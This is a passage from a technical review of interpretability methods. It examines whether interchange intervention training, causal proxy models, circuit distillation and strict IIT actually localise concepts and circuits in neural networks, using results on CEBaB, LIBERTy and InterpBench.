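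Distillation doesn't preserve every circuit. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested the same two models on two tasks with well-studied circuits. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18" with a later year. The student gives later years a total probability of 0.750, against the teacher's 0.855. Its head in layer 4 attends to the same tokens as the teacher's in layer 9, with a mean correlation of 0.945. On the other task, choosing the right one of two names, accuracy falls from 94.8% for the teacher to 35.2% for the student, well below chance. None of the student heads they examined takes over the role of the teacher's late heads that copy the right name.

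The student's perplexity is about 50% higher than the teacher's. Neither this gap nor DIITO's lower perplexity can show which mechanisms survived distillation and which were lost.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's fewer layers. That remains a guess, since they studied only two circuits in one pair of models. For the surviving circuit, they compared attention patterns but did not trace the full chain of cause and effect.

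Summary scores for structure need as much care as those for behaviour. Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score that combines how similar matched components are with how similarly they affect the task. GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 on the task with two names, but the performance figures published with that score imply that the student favours the wrong name on average, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which were never teacher and student, score 0.77 on number sequences. A high score evidently doesn't mean that the student has a working copy of the teacher's mechanism.

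### Distilling a known circuit

In the most relevant later work, *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) train students to copy a particular mechanism without using swaps, then look for that mechanism in the students. The teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students are versions with 1 and 3 billion. They disable each relevant attention head in turn and pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect on performance. An added loss then trains paired heads to have similar representations, meaning that both treat the same inputs as alike.

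They include the kind of controls that DIITO lacks. The table gives accuracy on entity tracking, where the model must identify which object is in which box, and on a test of reasoning about people's beliefs. In all but the first two rows, training changes only the heads in the student's circuit.

| Training | Tracking, 1B | Tracking, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
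| Teacher's answers, whole model | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers + random head pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Answers + whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers + matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Training on random pairs leaves the student worse than no training, so the choice of pairs matters. Matching whole layers is the more demanding control because it is a sensible method in its own right, and matched heads beat it by two to five points.

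Wadhwa and colleagues also test the mechanism directly, in the smaller student on new entity-tracking prompts. The similarity of paired heads rises from 0.37 to 0.71, but they trained the student to increase it. Attention to the correct object is better evidence, because no loss targeted it. This attention rises from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on the teacher's answers alone.

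The strongest evidence comes from path patching, which measures a head's effect on the answer by replacing the signal it sends to later parts of the network. Before training, the rank correlation between the importance of student heads and their paired teacher heads is 0.18. Training on answers raises it to 0.27, and adding the matched-head loss raises it to 0.55. The student's heads have thus moved towards the causal roles of their teacher counterparts, but the match is far from complete, and the test covers only one stage of the circuit.

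This approach needs an already identified teacher circuit, while DIITO needs only a plausible alignment of layers between the two models. Researchers could make the same measurements on a student trained with DIITO, but no published study appears to have done so, or to have measured such a student's interchange accuracy.

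## Causal proxy models for explaining a classifier by concepts

A sentiment classifier reads a restaurant review and predicts a rating from one to five stars. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used IIT to train a second network, a proxy, to predict how the classifier's output would change if only one aspect of the meal, such as the service, had been different. The proxy was much more accurate than earlier methods. But a simpler proxy, trained without internal swaps, did about as well, so accurate explanations don't show that the concepts ended up in their assigned places.

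### Reviews that differ in one concept

Nobody can observe the right answer to such a question, because a diner writes one review of one meal, and the review they would have written after the same meal with worse service doesn't exist. Comparing the average reviews for good and bad service doesn't solve the problem, because restaurants with bad service may also have worse food.

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a benchmark around the next best thing, approximate counterfactuals written by people. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each one to meet a goal, such as making the service positive, while keeping everything else the same. This expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. The edits concern four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), and each concept is positive, negative or unknown, which means that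 the text doesn't mention it. Five crowdworkers labelled every text for each concept and gave it an overall rating. A simplified example from the paper shows the structure:

| Goal of the edit | Text | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
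| Noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

With such a pair, one can simply run the classifier N on both texts. The difference between its two lists of scores is the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). For an original review x and its edited version x′,

$$\text{ICaCE}_N(x, x') = N(x') - N(x).$$

An explanation method has to estimate this difference from the original review and a description of the change, without seeing the edited text. Its ICaCE error is the average distance between its estimate and the measured effect, over all test pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. For a measured effect y and an estimate ŷ,

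$$\text{L2} = \|y - \hat{y}\|, \qquad \text{cosine} = 1 - \frac{y \cdot \hat{y}}{\|y\|\,\|\hat{y}\|}, \qquad \text{norm difference} = \big|\,\|y\| - \|\hat{y}\|\,\big|.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the classifier gives the review with the rude waiter probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for one to five stars. For the version with the friendly waiter, it gives 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The effect of the better service is then (0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.3, +0.5), and its length is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25) = 0.6. Three possible estimates score as follows:

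| Estimate | Predicted change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size | (0, −0.05, −0.05, −0.15, +0.25) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| A fall to three stars | (0, −0.1, +0.5, −0.3, −0.1) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No change | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 | undefined | 0.60 |

The cosine distance measures only error in the effect's direction, and the norm difference measures only error in its size, so the second estimate gets a perfect norm difference even though it predicts a worse rating for better service. L2 depends on both. When a method predicts no change, L2 equals the norm difference.

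### The two proxies

Both proxies start as a copy of the classifier, with the same architecture and weights, and only the proxy P changes in training. One loss keeps its ordinary outputs close to the classifier's:

$$L_{\text{mimic}} = \text{CE}\big(N(x),\ P(x)\big),$$

where CE is the softened cross-entropy familiar from distillation. A second loss, with three times the weight, teaches the proxy what the classifier does when a concept changes. The two versions differ in how the proxy receives the news of the change.

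The input version gets an extra token at the end of the review. There is one such token t for each possible change, for example "service becomes positive", and its meaning has to come from training. The loss is

$$L_{\text{IN}} = \text{CE}\big(N(x'),\ P(x;\, t)\big).$$

The hidden-state version gets no token. Instead, Wu and colleagues assign each concept C to its own slice of neurons, H, and use IIT. A training step for the review with the rude waiter goes like this:

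1. The classifier processes the edited review with the friendly waiter. Its output is the target.
2. The proxy processes a source s, which can be any training review with positive service, even one about a different restaurant. The software stores the service slice.
3. The proxy processes the original review, and the stored slice overwrites its own service slice.
4. The loss compares the result with the target.

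In symbols,

$$L_{\text{HI}} = \text{CE}\big(N(x'),\ P_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(x)\big).$$

The proxy does not process the edited review in this step, so information about the change can reach it only through the stored slice. As in DIITO, one network imitates another, but the target here is the classifier's response to an ordinary text rather than to a mixture of hidden states. The hidden-state version also has a multi-task objective.

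For BERT, the slices lie in the first token's vector at layer 10. Each of the four slices has 192 dimensions, so together they fill the 768-dimensional vector. RoBERTa uses layer 8 instead. For GPT-2, the slices fill the final token's vector at the last layer. The fourth classifier, an LSTM, has 64-dimensional slices in its vector for the whole review.

Wu and colleagues train the proxies with two kinds of approximate counterfactual. The human-written edits in CEBaB give 19,684 training pairs. The cheaper alternative pairs a review with another real review that has a different label for the concept in question but the same labels for the other three, which gives 74,574 pairs. The two reviews in such a pair can describe different meals in very different words.

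To explain a new review, one appends the right token or swaps in a slice from a training review with the right label. The estimate is the proxy's output minus the classifier's output on the unchanged review.

### How accurate the explanations are

In *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues found that most existing methods couldn't beat a simple baseline. The baseline finds another review with the concept labels that the edited text should have and runs the classifier on it. One of the better methods, the S-Learner, predicts the four concept labels from the text and fits a logistic regression from those labels to the classifier's output. It then estimates a concept's effect by changing that concept's label.

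The table shows L2 errors on the test set. The first row gives the best result of any earlier method for each classifier. The S-Learner and the hidden-state proxy were both trained with the human-written edits. Wu and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
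| Hidden-state proxy | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Wu and colleagues also swapped slices in the original BERT classifier, without training a proxy, and got an L2 error of 0.80 and a norm difference of 0.76. Because the two are nearly equal, the swaps must have hardly changed the output, and the typical real effect must be about 0.8. The best earlier method, with an error of 0.74, was therefore only slightly better than predicting no change. The proxy removes a little under half of the error.

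The cosine distances need more caution, because running the classifier on a randomly chosen review beats the best earlier method for all four classifiers. For BERT, the distance is 0.53 with random reviews and 0.59 with the best earlier method. Random reviews probably do well because the measured effect and the estimate both subtract the classifier's output on the original review, so they tend to point the same way even if the random review has nothing to do with the change. The hidden-state proxy still has a real advantage, since its cosine distances, from 0.36 to 0.46, are well below those of random reviews.

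Another baseline used GPT-3 to write the edited review. Wu and colleagues showed it six examples of human edits, asked for a new one, and ran the classifier on the result. The L2 error was 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM. The first two errors are within 0.02 of the hidden-state proxy's, and the third is lower than the proxy's. GPT-3 did considerably worse with sampled reviews as examples.

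Wu and colleagues argue that the proxies' gains come from the explicit counterfactual training and not just from extra data, because the same data barely helped the S-Learner. The S-Learner is a weak control, though, because it reduces every review to four labels and so could make little use of more text.

The input version is a much better control for the question of structure. It trains on the same pairs and the same targets as the hidden-state version, but nothing assigns a concept to any particular neurons. For BERT with human-written edits, the results are almost identical:

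| Proxy | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input version | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state version | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Wu and colleagues report a slight advantage for the hidden-state version with sampled counterfactual reviews and for the input version with human edits. With the sampled reviews, the two versions' cosine distances differ by only 0.01 for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

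A network can therefore learn to predict the effect of a change in service without representing service in a designated location. The hidden-state proxy's accurate explanations are a good reason to use it, but they aren't evidence of localisation. On this benchmark, the proxy's success comes from the counterfactual targets, much as success in the digit task came from the causal model's labels.

The comparison may even slightly favour the hidden-state version, because Wu and colleagues chose its settings using errors on the test set. They tried six layers and five slice widths for the transformer networks and used the best settings for their other results. The location made a substantial difference, and wider slices generally did better.

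### Evidence that the slices carry the concepts

Wu and colleagues say that the hidden-state loss forces the proxy to store all causally relevant information about a concept in its slice, but the loss requires less than that. As in the sentence-pair experiment, BERT's later layers can still read the original words after a swap, and the loss penalises this only if it changes the answer. On an ordinary review, with no swap, the slice and the words agree, and the network may use either or both. For each of the following results, the question is whether it is evidence about this ordinary case.

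In one experiment, Wu and colleagues removed parts of the training. The table gives the L2 error after swaps, with the macro-F1 score for ordinary predictions in brackets. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the five ratings, and higher is better.

| Network | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden-state proxy | 0.45 (0.69) | 0.47 (0.71) | 0.41 (0.68) | 0.54 (0.59) |
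| Without the multi-task objective | 0.47 (0.69) | 0.49 (0.70) | 0.43 (0.67) | 0.56 (0.59) |
| Without the IIT loss | 0.79 (0.60) | 0.81 (0.39) | 0.66 (0.58) | 0.73 (0.59) |
| Original classifier, no proxy training | 0.80 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.70) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.73 (0.60) |

Without the IIT loss, the swaps worked no better than in the original classifier, even though the multi-task objective still trained each slice to reveal its concept. The RoBERTa comparison is confounded, because the network without the IIT loss also became a poor classifier. But the LSTM's swaps failed too, even though it kept its accuracy.

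This establishes that the IIT loss makes the swaps effective, but it is little evidence of how the network processes unswapped reviews. The input version would presumably ignore its extra tokens if it had not been trained on them, and that would not show that it normally processes service through those tokens. Both networks have learned to respond to a signal that they receive only in training and explanation.

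In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues changed how they chose the source, which normally has the desired label, such as positive service. When they drew sources at random, the L2 error rose from 0.47 to 0.72 for RoBERTa and from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-2. Using labels predicted by the proxy's own multi-task classifier to choose sources, instead of human labels, did not increase the error. So the effect of a swap depends on the concept's value in the source, as it should.

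Random sources are a coarse test, though, because many of them carry the wrong value. A random token would presumably ruin the input version's explanations too. A more precise test of the service slice would compare sources that agree on service but differ on food. If the output still varied with the food, the slice would contain more than service. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test.

Their experiment on removing bias hints that the slices are not cleanly separated. They swapped in a food slice from reviews that don't mention food, which should make BERT's predicted rating independent of how good the food was. The correlation between the food label and the prediction fell by 57.5%, so much of the dependence remained. The correlations for other concepts also changed. Some of that change might be legitimate, since the concepts can be correlated in the reviews themselves, but one would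 hope not to see it if the slices were cleanly separated.

The attributions are the only one of these results that looks directly at ordinary processing. They use integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while moving from a blank text to the real one, to estimate how much each word contributes to a positive prediction. Wu and colleagues count only the gradient that passes through one concept's slice. They show the results for a single review, which complains of loud music and tasteless decorations but praises friendly waiters and delicious pasta. The total contributions through each slice are:

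| Network | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Proxy without the IIT loss | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Proxy without the multi-task objective | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Full hidden-state proxy | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

The signs should be negative for ambiance and noise and positive for food and service. The proxy without the multi-task objective gets all four right, and words such as "loud" and "friendly" stand out in the appropriate slices. It also wrongly attributes "delicious" to service, as Wu and colleagues point out. They discuss this proxy in the main text and give the full version's figures in an appendix.

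In the full version, the food slice wrongly contributes −0.88 to a positive prediction for a review that praises the food. The appendix shows that during training this contribution rises to +1.54 in the second epoch, falls to +0.62 by the sixth, and is negative in the final network. The full version gives the most accurate explanations, so at least for this review, better explanations came with a food slice that made less sense.

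One review can't show how the slices behave in general. The method also ignores any influence that passes around the slice rather than through it. In their later work on CLIP, Zur and colleagues measured the influence along both routes and averaged over many texts, so their evidence for localisation is more convincing than this example.

### Explaining the original classifier or the proxy itself

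A proxy can serve two purposes, and the evidence differs for each.

The first is to explain the original classifier. For this purpose, the proxy is used to predict outputs, and its ICaCE error is the right measure of success. Its slices don't show where the original classifier keeps the concepts. Swapping the same slices in the original BERT had almost no effect, so that network evidently doesn't rely on them in this way, and they acquired their role only when the proxy was trained.

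The second purpose is to replace the classifier. If the proxy makes the predictions, its explanations are about the model in use. Wu and colleagues suggest this because the proxies are about as accurate as the originals. With human-written edits, the hidden-state version's macro-F1 is between 0.01 lower and 0.03 higher than the original's. Similar scores don't guarantee that the two models agree on individual reviews, but someone who just needs a good classifier may not mind.

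To test this use, Wu and colleagues had each proxy explain itself. They measured the effect of an edit on the proxy's own output and compared it with the proxy's estimate. In the L2 error, the output on the unchanged review cancels out:

$$\big(P(x') - P(x)\big) - \big(P_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(x) - P(x)\big) = P(x') - P_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(x).$$

The test therefore asks whether swapping a slice gives the same output as rewriting the review. This is more relevant to ordinary processing than the other swap results, because one side of the comparison is an ordinary text with no swap. The L2 errors are:

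| Classifier | Sampled, input | Sampled, hidden-state | Human, input | Human, hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The hidden-state version does better in every comparison, and with sampled counterfactuals the gap is large for three of the four classifiers. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that IIT leads the network to localise concepts.

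There are reasons to be cautious about the hidden-state version's advantage. With human-written edits, it is only 0.02 to 0.04, and the hidden-state version's standard deviation for the three transformers is 0.03 or 0.04. The large gaps depend on the input version's results with sampled counterfactuals, which look odd. For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, its L2 errors are identical, including the standard deviations, to its errors in explaining the original classifier. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the other two distances are identical too. This could happen if the input version's ordinary outputs were almost the same as the original's, which the mimic loss encourages. It could also be a copying error, in which case GPT-2's 0.41 and 0.55 measure different things and can't be compared.

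L2 self-explanation scores are also better for networks that respond weakly. A network that gave every review the same scores would get a perfect result, since neither an edit nor a swap would change its output. The proxies are too accurate to be doing this, but a less confident network would still benefit to some degree. The cosine distance doesn't have this problem. With sampled counterfactuals, it is still lower for the hidden-state version for GPT-2 (0.39 against 0.47) and the LSTM (0.42 against 0.50), but not for RoBERTa (0.48 against 0.46). So the hidden-state version probably has a real advantage for some classifiers.

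Self-explanation measures how closely the proxy's output on the edited review matches its output after a swap, so even a perfect score would not show how the proxy produces either one. When it reads the edited review, it might get the information about service from the words "friendly waiter" by a route that bypasses the slice. After a swap, it might get the same information from the slice and produce the same output. To learn which route the network normally uses, one would have to disable the slice or everything around it.

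Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, found that weak responses can mislead in practice. They audited image models that predict readable concepts before the final label, so that an expert can correct a concept and update the prediction. These models involve no interchange interventions. One training objective reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons on breast ultrasound images, but it reduced the benefit by more. They also compared an ordinary model with one trained to prepare for corrections, adding each model's responses to the same uncorrected predictions. When they started from the ordinary model's predictions, they found no evidence that this training widened the range of useful corrections. The order of the two models reversed when they started from the other model's predictions, and on bird photographs the differences were negligible. The result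 doesn't count against IIT, but it suggests reporting how strongly a proxy responds alongside its self-explanation error.

### Later comparisons and a different benchmark

Language models soon became strong competitors on CEBaB. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used them to rewrite reviews, as the GPT-3 baseline had done, and ran the classifier on the results. They also tried matching, which looks for a similar existing review with the desired concept value. They call the proxies effective but object that each new classifier needs its own, and they left the proxies out of their comparison.

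Their best editor was T5-base, a fairly small language model that they trained on CEBaB's human edits. The table gives L2 errors for the two classifier architectures that appear in both papers:

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| T5 editor, one edit | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| T5 editor, average of ten edits | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT with three examples, one edit | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Best matching method, one match | 0.70 | 0.68 |
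| Hidden-state proxy | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The last row comes from Wu and colleagues, whose classifiers and averaging may differ slightly. The scales still seem close, because the baseline that picks a review by its labels scores 0.81 for BERT in both papers, and 0.79 in one and 0.83 in the other for RoBERTa. On these figures, an editor that uses no information about the classifier's internals explains it at least as well as a proxy with a slice for each concept. The input version supported the same conclusion. The proxy still has the practical advantage that it can explain a review without generating any text.

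Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), who introduce the more recent benchmark *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reference effects come from people editing a finished text, which only approximates the text that a different situation would have produced. They instead generate texts with a causal model. The model first draws values for concepts such as age, education and work experience, some of which influence others. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a template and a short description of the author. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, let the change affect the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same template and author. Since GPT-4o always picks its most probable output here, no other random variation enters.

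They built three such datasets, about workplace violence against nurses, the diagnosis of diseases and the screening of job applicants. On these, the ranking from CEBaB reverses. The figures are averages of the three distances, each over five explained models:

| Benchmark | Best matching method | Counterfactuals from a prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| LIBERTy | 0.34 | 0.55 |

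Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because they imitate the way people edit short reviews. Matching has its own advantage on LIBERTy, where it does well because the texts it retrieves came from the same causal model as the reference. The best method also uses a text encoder fine-tuned on the same task as several of the explained models. Its error is 0.16 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, for which language-model edits have an error of 0.58.

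The proxies weren't among the eight methods in this comparison, but the criticism applies to them. With human-written edits, they train and test on texts by crowdworkers who followed the same instructions, so some of their accuracy may come from learning how those people edit. The input version's L2 error for BERT is 0.45 with human edits and 0.63 with sampled reviews. This gap may partly reflect editing habits and partly how poorly two reviews of different meals match. LIBERTy could help separate these effects. Its training data contain no counterfactual pairs, so a proxy would have to learn from sampled texts, and its test references don't depend on human editors.

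## Testing whether components outside the alignment do the work

A network can pass every swap test used in IIT and still depend on components that the causal model leaves out. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found this in small transformers while building the benchmark *InterpBench*, and concluded that plain IIT doesn't correctly install the intended circuits. They proposed strict IIT (SIIT), which almost eliminated the effect of each of these components when tested individually. But some of their networks still failed when they disabled all of these components together.

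### A spare component that relays the value

The IIT loss limits the unaligned part of the network only indirectly.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a causal model that computes 3x + 2. In a simplified version of their example, the causal model first computes V = 3x and then outputs V + 2. The network has two components, A and S, and the alignment assigns V to A. In the intended circuit, A passes its value straight to the output and S plays no part. Suppose that training produces this network instead:

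$$A = 3x, \qquad S = A, \qquad \text{output} = S + 2.$$

The output never reads A directly and gets A's value only through S. The table shows what happens with a base input of 1 and a source input of 4:

| Run | A | S | Network's output | Intended circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no swap | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Source, no swap | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Base with A from the source | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
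| Base with S from the source | 3 | 12 | 14 | 5 |

When a swap changes A, S copies the new value, so the output matches the causal model's for every pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%. With a squared-error loss, the IIT loss is exactly zero, so the zero-loss theorem applies. Only the run in the last row reveals the role of S, and IIT never includes that run.

Whether omitting S is a fault depends on the purpose of the causal model. "Multiply by three, then add two" correctly summarizes how the network reaches its answer. But it is wrong as an account of which components matter, and anyone who removed S as irrelevant would break the network.

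The position of S also matters. Suppose S took x directly as input, in parallel with A. After a swap of A, the network would combine A from one input with S from another, and a perfect score would require the answer to follow A regardless of S. Swapping S alone would create the same kind of mixture with the two inputs reversed, so the answer would still follow A and wouldn't change. In a network this small, a spare component can matter despite a perfect score only if it comes before or after A on the way to the output. Larger networks allow more possibilities because several spare components can interact.

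### Programs with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues wanted transformers with known circuits so that researchers could check methods for discovering circuits. They started with programs in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns these programs into transformer weights. The resulting transformer has a known circuit but is very unlike an ordinary network, since most of its weights and activations are zero.

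They therefore used each compiled transformer as the causal model and trained a new transformer to match it. The causal model's variables are its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its MLPs, which process each position separately. They aligned each MLP with the MLP in the same layer of the new transformer, and each head with a randomly chosen head in that layer. The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are outside the circuit.

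The main evaluation covers 16 tasks. Two have numerical answers, such as the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The other 14 are classification tasks, such as removing consecutive duplicates or detecting spam by keywords. Training used between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs per task.

Gupta and colleagues test each component by resample ablation. The node effect of a component U is the share of base and source pairs for which the answer after the swap is no longer the correct one for the base, y_b:

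$$\text{effect}(U) = \text{share of pairs } (b, s) \text{ with } \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, U) \neq y_b.$$

For numerical tasks, a difference of 0.05 or more counts as a change. A component outside the circuit should have an effect of zero.

For classification they also use a finer measure, based on the KL divergence D between the network's output and the correct answer for the base:

$$d(U) = \frac{D(\text{base with } U \text{ swapped}) - D(\text{base})}{D(\text{source}) - D(\text{base})}.$$

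A value of 0 means the swap did no damage, and a value of 1 means it did as much damage as replacing the whole input.

### The result for plain IIT

All the IIT networks reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data. Gupta and colleagues report the networks' node effects only in plots. On seven randomly chosen tasks, components outside the circuit consistently have high effects in the IIT networks and low effects in the compiled and SIIT networks. On five classification tasks, the KL measure is also high outside the circuit for most of the IIT networks. In a plot covering all 16 tasks, several components outside the circuit have larger effects under IIT than under SIIT.

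This is good evidence that IIT doesn't reliably confine a computation to the intended components, even when the interchange score is perfect. It is weaker evidence about how often or how badly IIT fails, because the paper reports neither an average effect nor a count of affected components. The comparison also leaves out ordinary training, so IIT may still have reduced the influence of outside components.

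Relays like S could explain how these networks get a perfect interchange accuracy score even though components outside the alignment are active. The test may also have been less demanding than a perfect score suggests. In a follow-up project described below, the researchers note that the earlier code calculated interchange accuracy for only one aligned component per validation batch, and that they changed it to average over all aligned components.

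### The strictness loss and its effect

At each training step, strict IIT picks at random one component U that has no counterpart in the causal model, swaps in its value from a source input, and trains the network to give the base input's correct answer anyway:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, U)\big).$$

In the relay example, swapping in S from the source gives 14 where the target is 5, a squared error of 81. The network can avoid this penalty by reading A directly and ignoring S.

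The ordinary task loss and the IIT loss each have a weight of 1, while the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In short training runs on four tasks, a strictness weight of about 0.5 worked best on average. Lower weights let outside components affect the answer more often, and higher weights reduced interchange accuracy. The 16 final networks reached 100% interchange accuracy, and their answers stayed the same in 100% of swaps of outside components, so strictness did not evidently reduce accuracy on these tasks.

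The table shows seven of the 16 SIIT networks. The last column gives accuracy after mean-ablating all components outside the alignment at once, which replaces each of their activations with its average over the dataset.

| Task | Strictness weight | Node effects inside the circuit | Largest node effect outside | Accuracy with all outside components at their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.0% |
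| Open minus closed brackets, as fractions | 0.4 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.00 | 52.5% |
| Copy the input | 0.4 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.01 | 63.2% |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 94.9% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.4 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.00 | 82.9% |
| Detect spam keywords | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100.0% |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.5 | 0.13–1.00 | 0.04 | 88.9% |

Single components inside the circuit have very clearly different effects from those outside it. On 12 of the 16 tasks, the effect of every outside component rounds to 0.00, and the largest effect of an outside component on any task is 0.09. On 11 tasks, swapping any circuit component changes the answer almost every time. One circuit component in the copying task has no effect at all, so the labelled circuit can contain parts that the network doesn't need.

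The last column is less reassuring, because average accuracy on the 14 classification tasks falls to about 86% and accuracy on the "x" task falls to zero. Gupta and colleagues point out that numerical tasks have a tight tolerance and that ablating many components together can put a network into states it never normally reaches. Both points are fair, but the "x" task still does poorly with a looser tolerance. Only 28.9% of its outputs are within 0.1 of the original and 84.1% are within 0.25, so more than half are off by between 0.1 and 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1.

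If the outside components had the same activations on every input, replacing those activations with their averages would change nothing. Some of them must therefore vary with the input in ways that matter when several change together. Replacing them all at once with their activations from a single source input would be a more natural test, but Gupta and colleagues don't report doing this for these 16 networks.

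Gupta and colleagues report zero ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero. In the bracket task, at least half of the components outside the alignment change 75% or more of the answers when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A component that always adds the same amount to the output, which the strictness loss permits, would also produce this result.

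### Resemblance to ordinarily trained networks

Gupta and colleagues compared the distributions of weights in one MLP matrix for the "x" task. The KL divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled transformer, 0.16 for SIIT and 0.12 for IIT. This comparison is fairly weak, because a histogram of weights doesn't show how the weights are arranged.

Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC, a method that looks for a circuit by removing connections that seem unimportant. They varied how much ACDC removed and recorded each network's accuracy with the rejected components ablated. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with an ordinary network's accuracy was 0.57 for compiled transformers, 0.80 for SIIT and 0.86 for IIT. By this measure, SIIT networks are closer to ordinary ones than compiled transformers are. They consider the differences between SIIT and IIT too small to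 support any substantial claim.

Gupta and colleagues applied the same node-effect test to GPT-2 small, using the published circuit for choosing the right one of two names. The mean effect is 0.028 inside the circuit and 0.009 outside, and some outside components have larger effects than some inside ones. These figures exclude the first layer's MLP, which isn't part of the labelled circuit and has an effect of 0.999. For the same task, they also trained a six-layer SIIT network on a simplified version of the circuit. Its outside components have effects of at most 0.001, compared with 0.48 to 1.00 for those inside. This sharp boundary is useful in a benchmark, but it is one way SIIT networks differ from natural ones.

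### Several circuits in one transformer

In a follow-up project, *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained transformers to contain several known circuits that share the same MLPs. Garriga-Alonso also worked on *InterpBench*, so this is not an independent check. The four tasks are checking whether brackets balance, checking whether left brackets outnumber right ones, removing consecutive duplicates and extracting unique tokens. A token at the start of each input identifies the task.

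The aim was to produce neurons that each respond to unrelated things, as many neurons in language models do. Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not get as far as testing whether such neurons appeared.

Their changes to the training matter more here. The original strictness loss swaps one component outside the alignment at a time. They worried that this could encourage backup behaviour, in which one component compensates when another is disturbed. For example, two spare heads might both duplicate the work of a circuit head, and a later MLP might discard whichever copy differed from the rest. Swapping either spare head alone would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the network used both.

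Their version includes each outside component in the swap with 50% probability, so that many change together. It also combines the three losses into one update, whereas the original method made a separate update for each. *InterpBench* later adopted these changes for 69 additional networks, most of which score at least 99.9% on ordinary, interchange and strict accuracy.

Neither project reports finding backup behaviour in a trained network, so it remains a conjecture. But it would fit the drop in accuracy that Gupta and colleagues found when they ablated all the components outside the alignment together in the original networks.

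Anders and Garriga-Alonso also found that some of the benchmark's early tasks did not work as intended and that others were "pure memorization". They considered five the most robust: the two numerical tasks, the frequency labels, the removal of duplicates and the extraction of unique tokens. Three of these are among the four tasks where components outside the alignment kept a measurable effect, so the cleaner results on the other tasks may partly reflect how easy those tasks are. Anders and Garriga-Alonso leave to future work the question of whether IIT and SIIT really do what researchers want.

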